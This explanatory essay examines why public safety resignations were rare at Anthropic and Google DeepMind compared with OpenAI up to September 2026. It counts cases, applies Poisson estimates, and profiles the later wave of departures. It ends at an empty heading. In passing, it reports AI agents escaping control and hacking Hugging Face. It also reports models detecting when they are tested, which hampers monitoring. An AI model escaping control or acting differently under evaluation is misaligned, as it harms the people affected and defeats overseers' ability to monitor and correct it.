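# Why public safety resignations have been rare at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

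## What a public safety resignation is and why these two labs stood out

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are frontier labs, companies that train some of the world's most capable general AI models. All three employ researchers who work on keeping the models under human control, and many of these researchers believe the technology could end in catastrophe. Some have resigned and told the public why. From 2023 until the summer of 2026, most of those who did so had worked at OpenAI and few had worked at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, a pattern that changed in September 2026.

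The earlier scarcity of resignations is odd because people at the different labs professed similar views about the danger. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. TIME called it the most unified statement the industry's leaders had yet made on the subject. Two research leaders at Anthropic have also written about their concerns while employed there. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), personally puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. Samuel Marks,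 who leads another research team, wrote in a personal capacity that at AI developers "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

Someone who holds such a view and works for a company that builds the technology would seem to have a strong reason to quit, or at least to speak up when leaving. Yet Nolan, writing in Fortune about the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, observed that the company "has largely avoided these rebukes" and that most of the public criticism had gone to OpenAI. But according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026), both Anthropic and OpenAI had seen high-profile resignations over safety in recent years. Both accounts can be right, since "largely" allows for a few exceptions and much depends on which departures one counts.

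### The three companies

Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 with a few colleagues, and in 2021 he, his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI colleagues founded Anthropic (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). They set it up as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests with a wider mission. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that the split came from a group inside OpenAI that had come to share strong beliefs after GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models. He was blunter three years later, when Business Today (2026) quoted him asking why anyone would argue with a person when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them".

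Huamani (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Anthropic has pitched itself as the more responsible and safety-minded of the leading companies. This makes any complaint from inside more serious, because a researcher who leaves Anthropic and calls it reckless contradicts the main claim that sets the company apart from its rivals.

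DeepMind launched in 2010, when many people thought of general AI as science fiction, as Hassabis reminded his staff in the announcement by Google DeepMind (2023). On 20 April 2023 Google merged it with the Brain team from Google Research to form Google DeepMind, a division of Alphabet. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as the company's latest move to keep from falling behind in the AI race. Alphabet is a very large listed company with many other businesses. Google DeepMind's researchers therefore work for an employer that makes decisions well beyond the lab, including about government contracts, and whose reputation depends less on AI safety than Anthropic's does.

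OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the comparison. Its charter commits it to developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as autonomous systems able to do most economically valuable work, in a way that benefits all of humanity. Since its founding it has employed many researchers on AGI safety, meaning techniques for ensuring that a future AGI does not cause a catastrophe. Because OpenAI also hired people on a promise about safety, the promise alone cannot explain why so few people denounced Anthropic.

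### The OpenAI departures of 2024

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman as chief executive, but he returned within days, and three board members focused on AGI safety lost their seats. William Saunders, a safety researcher, left early in 2024, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, quit in April. In mid-May Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, announced his exit. He and Jan Leike headed the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than all humans combined. Leike followed at once with a post that said only "I resigned", Fortune (2024) reported.

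Leike gave his reasons by the end of that week. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, quote him as saying that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities, until the disagreement reached a breaking point. According to Lawfare, OpenAI had publicly pledged a fifth of its computing power to Superalignment when it created the team, but Leike wrote that in recent months his people had been "struggling for compute" for their research. OpenAI dissolved the team within days and moved its work into other research groups.

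By then, at least seven people who worked on the safety of future AGI had left since November, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at the company remained, so close to half had left within months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He said the departures were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up". He complained of a chilling effect on research about the risks of AGI and of the communications and lobbying staff's growing say over what researchers could publish. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company was proud of its safety record and thought rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

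These numbers made OpenAI the standard example of a lab that loses its safety staff, but the estimate comes from one former employee with a low opinion of the company. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he could not speak to the reasons behind all of the resignations, though he suspected that the others shared his view. Goldman names eight people who left around that time, including the co-founder John Schulman, but gives no stated reason for any of them. Much of what people call the exodus therefore consists of departures that observers have interpreted using a few public explanations from others who left. For a fair comparison, anyone who counts unexplained exits against OpenAI has to do the same for Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

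An open letter of 4 June 2024 shows that public protest came mainly from OpenAI staff. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) asked AI companies to let current and former employees criticise them over risk. Of its 13 signatories, 11 were current or former OpenAI staff. The other two came from Google DeepMind: Ramana Kumar, who had left, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had earlier worked at Anthropic. Nobody signed as a current employee of Anthropic. That doesn't necessarily mean its staff had confidence in the company, because open letters often circulate among former colleagues, and this one appeared weeks after a public row over OpenAI's exit contract, which had forbidden leavers to criticise the company.

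### Three kinds of departure

A *public safety resignation* is a voluntary departure in which the person says publicly, under their own name, that concern about AI risk was a reason for leaving. It need not be the only or main reason. Leike's resignation is the model case. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of the Superalignment team, does not qualify because OpenAI reportedly fired him for leaking information. Six people who signed the June 2024 letter do not qualify because they signed anonymously, and four of them still worked at OpenAI.

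Sutskever left the same team in the same week, but his was a *quiet exit*, meaning a departure without any public statement of a safety reason. He did post a farewell, in which he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that is "both safe and beneficial". Reporters tied his departure to the board crisis, but it counts as a quiet exit whatever his motives were, because the term depends only on what a person says publicly.

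A *delayed statement* comes from someone who leaves quietly and then, weeks or months later, publicly gives a safety reason for leaving. The few days between Leike's two posts are too short to count as a delay. Josh Engels, for example, left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team to join METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and posted his reasons about three weeks later, on the weekend of 12 and 13 September 2026. The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026) quotes him on "a terrifying chance that AI systems cause immense harm in the next five years". He also disclosed that he had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. A count made on 1 September would have listed Engels as a quiet exit, so every count of public resignations is provisional.

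The hardest resignations to classify are those where the answer depends on what counts as AI risk. Mrinank Sharma led the safeguards research team at Anthropic until February 2026, when he resigned with a letter that drew wide attention. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* reports that he feared a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one, and that he was proud of his work at the company and wanted to study poetry. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Whether this was a safety resignation depends on how broadly the term is defined. Google DeepMind's borderline case is Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who left in June 2026 and explained why in July. According to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*, he objected to a deal that let the American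 military use Google's models in classified work. That is a concern about how people will use AI, which is different from the fear that AI will escape human control.

### What a low number can mean

A lab may have very few public safety resignations because its staff are satisfied with how it handles the risk, because money, contracts or the lack of a better alternative keep dissatisfied staff from leaving, or because staff leave without speaking publicly. An outsider who sees only the number of public resignations cannot tell which explanation applies. High retention would at most rule out the last one, since retention figures don't distinguish people who stay out of conviction from those who stay for their shares.

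Satisfaction is also hard to define for people who think their own industry may kill everyone. Marks wrote that companies keep building partly because of commercial pressure and partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. A researcher who accepts the second reason can be badly frightened by AI and still think that staying at the most careful lab is the best available choice. That would partly explain why public resignations have been rare at Anthropic, since alarm would be a reason to stay. It explains less about Google DeepMind, which has never made the same claim to be more careful than other labs.

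People can stay at a lab long after their doubts begin. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he had started to think about leaving OpenAI before the board crisis of November 2023. He left in April 2024, at least five months later, and regretted waiting. People with concerns may also stay silent. The signatories of the June 2024 letter wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns to anyone but the companies themselves, and some feared retaliation. Most of them were talking about OpenAI, the lab with the most public critics. If people felt unable to speak even there, the smaller number of critics at other labs is weak evidence that those labs' employees are content.

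Discontented employees can also stay in their jobs. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, including Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development, and presumably nearly all of them stayed. Later that year Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with disputes at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Mint's summary of the report, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*, some researchers at the two companies wanted to pause the training of more powerful models, and several doubted how seriously management took safety.

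Five explanations for the scarcity are worth testing. Anthropic may hire people who already accept its bet that a careful company should be at the frontier, which makes them harder to disillusion. The people most likely to protest may have already done so by leaving OpenAI for Anthropic when they lost faith in OpenAI. Employees may stay or keep quiet because they have unvested shares or want their shares to rise in value. Contracts may forbid departing employees from criticising the company or make it harder for them to join a rival. Finally, staff may object internally or leave without a statement because they expect this to do more good than resigning in public. These explanations can overlap. A reputation for safety, for example, could contribute to several of them by keeping people from leaving or by making those who do leave reluctant to speak.

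Until the autumn of 2026 there were few cases to test them on. Then Engels and Bilal Chughtai, both members of Google DeepMind's AGI safety staff, went public within about a week of Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Chughtai wrote that he too was extremely concerned about where the technology was heading. DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026) reports that he pointed to the OpenAI agents that had escaped control and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October two more researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, left Google DeepMind over its military contracts.

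Hiring practices and contract terms tend to change slowly, so they cannot easily explain on their own why people began speaking out within days. Alarming events can explain it, and so can the example of the first person to speak out, which makes it easier for others to follow. The stronger evidence is in the details of each case: how long the person had worked at the lab, what they gave up by leaving, which contracts bound them, and whether they had objected internally first.

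## How many people left publicly over safety before September 2026

At least three people who left OpenAI between 2021 and August 2026 said publicly that concern about AI risk was a reason they left. In the same period, one person left Anthropic with a warning about several dangers, including AI, and one left Google DeepMind over a military contract, but these are less clear examples of leaving over safety. With numbers this small, a slight change in what counts as a safety resignation can change how the companies compare.

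This count includes named people who left voluntarily and publicly gave a safety reason for leaving. They could give the reason after they left, as long as they did so by the end of August 2026. The count excludes Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher who left OpenAI quietly, because he did not make his complaint public himself. Landymore recounts in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that before leaving, Cunningham sent colleagues a message accusing the company of turning his team into a propaganda arm.

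### The clear cases

Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders all meet the rule. In the week he left, Leike blamed OpenAI's neglect of safety. According to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*, a list of researchers who have quit, Kokotajlo left because he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to manage superintelligent systems. He told Fortune (2024) that people focused on AGI safety were being "increasingly marginalized". The Chinese blog 不懂经 (2026), in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, summarised *New York* magazine's interviews with eight former lab employees. In his interview, Kokotajlo recalled that OpenAI's leaders listened carefully to everyone, said they agreed and then did nothing.

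According to NDTV, Saunders explained after leaving OpenAI that its culture had made thorough safety testing difficult. He compared the company to the Titanic and said many people there thought it could be three years away from something dangerous.

NDTV also lists Ilya Sutskever, saying he left over disagreements about how OpenAI handled safety research. But eight months after he left, Fortune (2025) noted that he had not publicly criticised the company's approach to safety, so his exit still counts as a quiet one.

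### Farewells that contain a warning

Steven Adler, another OpenAI safety researcher, left in November 2024 and announced it in January 2025. Fortune covered the announcement because he warned that the labs were taking a risky gamble with humanity. He made clear that he feared the technology but did not say that this was why he left.

Mrinank Sharma's letter to his colleagues at Anthropic is a harder case of the same problem. He posted it on X on his last day, 9 February 2026, and later that week on his blog as *Why I Left Anthropic*. Most of the letter is warm. He thanks his colleagues for their kindness and their willingness to make difficult decisions, and says he has achieved what he wanted to, including work on sycophancy (the tendency of AI models to flatter their users), defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and one of the first AI safety cases (structured arguments that a system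 is safe enough to use). He then writes that the world is in peril and that people at Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He says he has seen the same failing in himself and in wider society.

Reporters interpreted Sharma's letter differently. Landymore called it "painfully devoid of specifics", and Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) said that he did not specify why he was leaving. NDTV reported that he resigned "after highlighting major internal friction", a much stronger claim than anything he wrote.

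A footnote partly explains the letter's vagueness. Sharma had written about the pressures in more detail in two internal documents, one of them about strengthening Anthropic's safety mission through "internal transparency and accountability". He said he would like to share them but that confidentiality agreements prevented it. The letter's lack of a specific charge is therefore poor evidence that he had none, though the documents may have contained only proposals.

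It is unclear whether Sharma gave safety as a reason for leaving. He wrote that he came to see what he must do by "holding this situation", and the situation includes danger from AI. Read literally, that counts as a safety reason, because AI risk need not be the main reason. But when he explains the purpose of leaving, he talks about integrity, poetry and questions that feel essential to him. The most defensible treatment is to group him with Adler, since both warned about AI as they left without clearly saying that the danger was why, and to count both or neither.

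### Objections to how people use AI

Alex Turner's case is difficult for a different reason. He was explicit about why he left, but his objection was to military use. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner says he spent months trying to prevent a contract that placed no restrictions on lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He left on 9 June 2026, after Google signed. His longer essay, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, appeared on 15 July, so his was a delayed statement. According to Free Press Journal's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*, he had worked on AI safety at the lab for more than two years and thought he would have stayed a few more months without the deal.

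Weapons that choose their own targets are an AI risk in the ordinary sense, which is a reason to count Turner among those who left over safety. He also argued that if safety-minded staff stay after the company has crossed their clearest line, nobody will believe their next commitment. That bears on every kind of AI risk, since much of what protects the public from a lab's models is the lab's own promises. A reason not to count him is that he did not claim Google DeepMind was losing control of its models. He anticipated this objection in an appendix to the longer essay, which discusses whether the affair has any impact on existential risk.

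Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in the same week as Sharma. She announced it in a *New York Times* essay about the company's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Global News quotes her concern that people tell chatbots about their medical fears and relationships, and that advertising built on that archive could manipulate them in ways nobody knows how to prevent. If AI risk is defined broadly enough to include Turner's objection, it must also include hers.

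### Google is larger than Google DeepMind

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, announced in May 2023 that he had left Google. He said he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, which he said had acted very responsibly. He meets every part of the rule, since concern about the risk was a reason for leaving even though he blamed nobody. But he had worked in Google's Brain team, not at DeepMind, and Google announced the merger of the two less than two weeks before his exit became public. It therefore makes little sense to treat him as someone who tried Google DeepMind and rejected it. His case does show that a senior researcher with no complaint against his employer can still feel that his job limits what he may say.

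René Mayrhofer, a director for the security of Google's Android system, is a similar borderline case. He resigned over the Pentagon contract, but he did not work for Google DeepMind, and his letter to colleagues became known through Business Insider. TechRadar reported that the letter was headed "Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass".

These distinctions probably explain a remark that seems to contradict the low count. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a September 2026 report on Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, other researchers, "particularly from Google", had already resigned over safety, but Axios didn't name them. A month earlier, Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) had mentioned "multiple employees" who said publicly that they resigned over the Pentagon deal. If Axios meant those people, it was counting military use as a safety issue and using "Google" to mean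 the whole company. There may then be more cases like Turner's at Google DeepMind, but the remark is not evidence that anyone had left the lab over fears of losing control of AI.

| Left | Person | Employer | Public reason or warning | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton | Google (Brain) | Wanted to speak freely about AI's dangers | His own statement | Clear, but not Google DeepMind |
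| Early 2024 | William Saunders | OpenAI | Culture hindered thorough safety testing | NDTV | Clear, delayed |
| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Lost trust in leaders' ability to manage superintelligence | NDTV | Clear |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike | OpenAI | Safety had "taken a backseat" | Fortune | Clear |
| Nov. 2024 | Steven Adler | OpenAI | Labs taking a risky gamble | Fortune | Warning, delayed |
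| Feb. 2026 | Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | World in peril from AI and other crises | Sharma's letter | Warning |
| Feb. 2026 | Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI | Advertising could manipulate users | Global News | Objection to a use |
| June 2026 | Alex Turner | Google DeepMind | Autonomous weapons and surveillance | Turner | Objection to a use, delayed |

The count also depends on the starting year, since Dario Amodei's group left OpenAI in 2020, just before the table begins. If the beliefs they shared count as a safety reason for all seven founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's clear cases rise from three to ten.

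### Loosening the rule

Each row below adds cases to those in the row above. The last row adds former employees who signed the June 2024 open letter: Jacob Hilton, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler from OpenAI, Ramana Kumar from Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda from Anthropic. All figures are minimums.

| Who counts | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who said AI risk was a reason for leaving | 3 | 0 | 0 |
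| Also those who warned about AI when announcing their exit | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Also those who left over a harmful use of AI | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Also former employees who signed the 2024 letter | 8 | 2 | 2 |

OpenAI comes first in every version of the count, however one classifies Sharma or Turner. The first three rows are more useful than the last, which uses too broad a definition. Signing a letter about risk is weak evidence of why a person changed jobs, perhaps years earlier, and Nanda had moved to another frontier lab.

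### Four factors behind each count

The number of public safety resignations at a lab in a given year is the product of four quantities:

*public safety resignations = staff × attrition rate × share of leavers with a safety reason × share of those who say so publicly*

This is true by definition if we take people at their word about their reasons. Landymore is less trusting and says such resignations are often self-exonerating advertisements for the person leaving or for their next company. That doesn't affect a count of public statements, but it would matter to anyone using the count to measure how many people were truly worried.

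Each explanation for why these resignations are rare affects one or more of the factors. Hiring people who already accept the company's mission would lower attrition and the share of leavers with a safety reason. Much the same would happen if people who lost faith in OpenAI moved to Anthropic and were satisfied there. Unvested shares would lower attrition, while shares that people keep after leaving could discourage them from criticizing the company in ways that might lower its value. A non-disparagement clause affects only whether people who leave speak publicly, whereas a ban on joining a rival makes leaving harder. A habit of objecting internally could keep people from leaving, or lead those who do leave to keep their farewells private.

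Kokotajlo's figures for OpenAI in 2024 show why the count alone cannot separate these effects. He estimated that about 14 of roughly 30 AGI safety staff had left. If Leike, Saunders and Kokotajlo were among the 30, then 3 of the 14, or 21 per cent, publicly gave safety as a reason. That percentage is the product of the last two factors, the share of leavers who left over safety and the share of those who said so publicly. It would be the same if all 14 left over safety and three said so, or if only three left over safety and all three said so. Kokotajlo suspected that the others shared his view, which, if correct, would put the truth nearer the first case.

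Suppose another lab also had 30 safety researchers and 21 per cent of its leavers also went public, but only a tenth of the researchers left each year. Three would leave each year, and on average 0.6 of them would go public. The lab would have no public safety resignations in more than half of all years, even though its leavers were as worried and outspoken as OpenAI's.

### Rates and chance

A fair comparison also has to allow for each lab's size, for example by dividing the number of cases by staff-years (one person employed for one year). Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts* reports that about 200 people, or 5 per cent of Google DeepMind's staff, signed a letter in May 2024, which implies roughly 4,000 employees. If the headcount had stayed at that level from the merger in April 2023 until August 2026, the lab would have had about 13,000 staff-years.

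Turner is then one case in 13,000 staff-years. OpenAI had five cases under the same wide definition. To match Google DeepMind's rate, it would have needed an average of about 20,000 employees over those 40 months, and it had far fewer. So Google DeepMind's rate per employee was lower, unless several of the people Axios left unnamed also worked there.

Anthropic is harder to judge. It started with seven founders in 2021, when OpenAI was already well established, and has accumulated fewer staff-years. Both companies then grew so fast that a headcount from any one date would be misleading. A more useful approach is to calculate how many clear cases we would expect at a lab of a given relative size if it had OpenAI's rate, and how often chance alone would produce fewer than that.

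The usual tool for this is the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur. If the expected number is λ, the chance of exactly *k* events is e^−λ × λ^k / k!. With three expected cases, the chance of none is e^−3, or 5 per cent, and the chance of exactly one is 15 per cent. A lab just like OpenAI would therefore have at most one case about 20 per cent of the time.

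| Other lab's staff-years relative to OpenAI's | Cases expected | Chance of none | Chance of none or one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1 | 37% | 74% |
| Half | 1.5 | 22% | 56% |
| Equal | 3 | 5% | 20% |
| Double | 6 | 0.2% | 2% |

If Anthropic had half of OpenAI's staff-years and the same underlying rate of public safety resignations, there would still be about a one in five chance that it had no clear case. The absence of cases is therefore not enough to support a theory about Anthropic's culture. Chance would be a very poor explanation for no cases at a lab twice OpenAI's size.

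Even these percentages make the contrast look firmer than it is, because they are calculated as if OpenAI's rate were known, when it is based on only three people. If OpenAI and another lab of equal size had the same unknown rate, each of the three cases would be equally likely to occur at either lab, and all three would occur at OpenAI one time in eight. If the other lab were half OpenAI's size, the chance would be 30 per cent.

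The three cases were not independent either. Saunders, Kokotajlo and Leike worked on closely related problems and left OpenAI within months of one another, soon after the crisis over Sam Altman's dismissal. It may be more accurate to count their public resignations as one episode. At that rate, a lab of the same size would have no such episode 37 per cent of the time.

Finally, if public resignations come mainly from safety teams, they should be compared with the number of safety researchers each lab employed rather than with its total headcount. Most employees of a large lab do not study catastrophic risk, and a lab can grow by thousands without hiring many who do. Google DeepMind's rate per employee could be low simply because safety researchers are a small minority of its staff.

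### What news reports miss or add

News coverage favours prominent people and striking phrases. Sharma ran a team and wrote that the world was in peril, and he was surprised by how widely people shared the letter. A junior researcher who gives a plainer safety reason to a few hundred followers may never appear on a list. Such omissions lower the count at every lab, probably most at the lab where reporters pay least attention. After 2024, reporters had good reason to look closely at OpenAI.

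Reporters also present separate departures as a wave. In February 2026, Tech Brew's *One exit after another* grouped at least four departures in a single week from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It acknowledged that the reasons varied but described a common thread of safety staff leaving over ethical concerns. Entrepreneur put two departing xAI co-founders in the same story as Sharma and Hitzig. Anyone who counts the people in such articles without checking what each one said will overcount safety resignations.

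The OpenAI count also has a strong bias in the other direction, toward undercounting. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on an AI safety forum, estimated that more than 500 former employees may have signed agreements not to criticise the company. At the time, only five had publicly reported being released from these agreements. Many of the 500 may have had nothing critical to say, but their silence is not evidence of that, and the true number of safety-motivated departures could be well above the number in the table.

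People who left recently had less time to make a delayed statement before this count closed, and someone who left in early 2026 had only a few months. Jeff Wu, who moved from OpenAI's Superalignment team to Anthropic in 2024 and later left Anthropic too, criticised both companies in *New York* magazine interviews published in October 2026, after the count closed. He thought Anthropic needed a story in which its competitors were evil to justify staying in the race.

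## The resignations of September to December 2026

Eight days after that count closed, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because AI companies were gambling with people's lives. By the start of December, at least five more former employees of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one former employee of OpenAI, had publicly given AI risk as a reason for leaving. At least two of those five, and probably four, had already left when Coxon made his announcement.

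### Coxon's announcement

News reports differ on the date of Coxon's post. Nolan wrote that he posted on Monday, while an Associated Press report carried in MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) gives Tuesday. Tuesday is right, because the number X gives every post encodes its time of publication, and the number on Coxon's post corresponds to just after 5 p.m. Pacific time on 8 September. He had resigned the same day, according to the text of the post in Infobae's *Un trabajador de Google abandona su puesto por temor a una IA* (2026).

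Coxon was a capabilities researcher, someone who makes models more powerful, rather than a safety researcher. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text, and had spent three years on it at OpenAI and Anthropic. The headline of *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) suggests that he spent all three at Anthropic, but he told Axios that he had been there for just four months. Most of his inside knowledge of frontier labs therefore came from OpenAI.

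He accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", Nolan reported. He said Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were locked in a race because they believed no rival would behave as responsibly.

In his interview with Axios, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that people under pressure to race would later cut corners or skip steps in oversight. He was also troubled that models can now detect when they are being tested, which makes them harder to monitor. These are objections to Anthropic's strategy more than to anything he had seen it do. Jan Leike's 2024 complaint about OpenAI was more concrete, because he said his own team had been short of computing power.

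More than 100 million people saw Coxon's posts overnight. He had given up shares that would have vested two months later, and he urged other researchers at the labs to call for different conditions.

### Three safety researchers who had already left

On 11 September, three days after Coxon spoke, Joe Benton wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that he had left two weeks earlier and would soon join METR, the non-profit evaluator. He had managed Anthropic's scalable oversight team, according to his social media profile, as reported in The Tribune's *Another AI Researcher quits, claims companies racing to build machines* (2026). Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check.

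Benton left because he thought AI companies needed more outside scrutiny. He argued that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing, and that people had learned of the attack on Hugging Face only because the agents broke out onto the open internet. He wanted companies to report near-misses, disclose their progress towards recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems) and submit to independent assessment. An employee of a lab cannot provide that independent assessment, so his concern about safety was also his reason for moving to METR.

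Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team around 22 August, also for METR, and explained why on X on 12 September, which The Indian Express (2026) dates to the 13th because of the time difference. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) had reported his concerns the evening before. He had enjoyed his work. *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports his argument that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliable enough to build their own successors safely. He did not find the recent incidents especially dangerous individually, but he thought they showed that current systems were not well enough aligned for recursive self-improvement.

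Bilal Chughtai, who worked on AGI safety and alignment at the same lab, posted on 14 September. Kanchwala reports that he called progress since early 2022 staggering and asked companies to slow their race and accept more scrutiny. His next job was to help more people work on reducing catastrophic risk from AI. 凤凰网's *谷歌员工因担忧超级智能辞职* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider's coverage, says that he left during the summer, and Financial Express' *'Want future work to be pro-human'* says that he resigned in August. Neither gives an exact date, but he had probably left before Coxon posted.

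### A chip engineer at Google DeepMind

Business Insider reported around 26 September that Robert O'Callahan, a software engineer in New Zealand, had resigned from Google. He built tools for designing computer chips, so he was not a safety researcher and, by his own account, did not work directly on AI capability. But his team at Google DeepMind was developing a new generation of chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already "progressing too fast". He told colleagues he could not find a project at Google that would not speed it up further. Google declined to comment, according to the Chinese news site iFeng.

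O'Callahan's farewell letter is dated 24 September on his blog, *Eyes Above The Waves*. In a later entry, he recalled resigning on a Friday, which was the 25th (O'Callahan, 2026).

O'Callahan's doubts were much older. In *Why I Signed The "Pause" Letter*, O'Callahan (2023), then working for Google, publicly backed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Two and a half years later, after three weeks visiting the lab's offices in different countries, he wrote in *AI And Jesus In Late 2025* (O'Callahan, 2025) that AI would most likely be disastrous for humanity and that he considered resigning almost every day. He stayed then because he thought his work was far removed from making AI more capable.

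The 2025 essay is also one of the few first-hand accounts of opinion inside Google DeepMind before anyone there resigned over loss of control. On his trip, O'Callahan asked colleagues what they expected from AGI. Most doubted it would be good for humanity on balance but felt it was inevitable, and he could not recall meeting anyone strongly confident that people would avoid disasters. Nobody brought up the subject unless he did. He had also heard that the strongest and most vocal critics had, to some extent, already left.

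This evidence comes from one engineer's conversations, and the remark about critics leaving is hearsay, but it does suggest that quiet exits had been happening at a lab with no clear public case. O'Callahan also reported that several colleagues said they would quit if Google let its chatbot offer erotic conversation, and he found it interesting that this was a brighter red line for them than the threat of extinction. Their reaction may help explain the kind of resignation Google DeepMind did have. Launching such a product is a distinct event, as was the Pentagon contract Alex Turner objected to, so employees know when to object, whereas a risk that rises a little each month gives them no clear moment to do so.

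### Robinson and Zarkesh

David Robinson, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, also resigned in October. He explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Business Today reports that he wanted the kind of safeguards found in nuclear power and aviation, and thought a company that learns by trial and error could not provide them. He agreed with other recently departed staff that AI companies were not being careful enough, but thought the remedy had to go deeper than particular rules or laws.

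Shaya Zarkesh was the last of the group to speak. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, written on 26 November and updated on 1 December, he said he had quit Anthropic about three months earlier, which puts his exit near the end of August (Zarkesh, 2026). He had joined in October 2024 to do reinforcement learning research, which trains models by rewarding good results, and rose to lead a team that built internal research infrastructure. He left in part because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off.

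| Person | Lab and work | Left | Spoke | Whom they mainly blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, pretraining | 8 Sept. | 8 Sept. | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic, safety | About 28 Aug. | 11 Sept. | The industry |
| Josh Engels | Google DeepMind, safety | About 22 Aug. | By 11 Sept. | The industry |
| Bilal Chughtai | Google DeepMind, safety | Summer, probably Aug. | 14 Sept. | The industry |
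| Robert O'Callahan | Google DeepMind, chip-design tools | 25 Sept. | 25 Sept. | The industry, and his own team's goal |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, safety | By Oct. | Oct. | OpenAI, and other companies |
| Shaya Zarkesh | Anthropic, reinforcement learning and infrastructure | About late Aug. | 26 Nov. | Anthropic |

The list is probably incomplete, particularly for October onwards, when a further resignation was less of a novelty for reporters.

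### Whom they blamed

None of the safety researchers who left Anthropic or Google DeepMind mainly blamed their own employer. Benton wrote that "this is not about one particular company", though he also thought Anthropic had been partly lucky to avoid an incident as bad as the one at Hugging Face. Engels and Chughtai described a problem common to all the labs. The accusations against Anthropic came from Coxon and Zarkesh, who had both worked on capabilities.

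In OpenAI's clear cases, by contrast, Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders all worked on safety or governance and blamed OpenAI in particular, as Robinson did in 2026. If safety staff are best placed to see whether a lab neglects safety, this is some evidence that the neglect was worse at OpenAI, or at least that its safety staff felt it more.

The fact that Benton and Engels spread the blame is not strong evidence, because they had other reasons to do so. Both were joining METR, which needs AI companies' cooperation to examine their most advanced models, so its new employees might prefer not to single one out. They may also have meant what they wrote. Someone who thinks competition forces every lab to underinvest in safety has little reason to complain about one of them.

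Three of the six people who left Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not work on safety, so comparing labs by the number of safety researchers they employed would leave out half the cases at these two.

### What had changed outside

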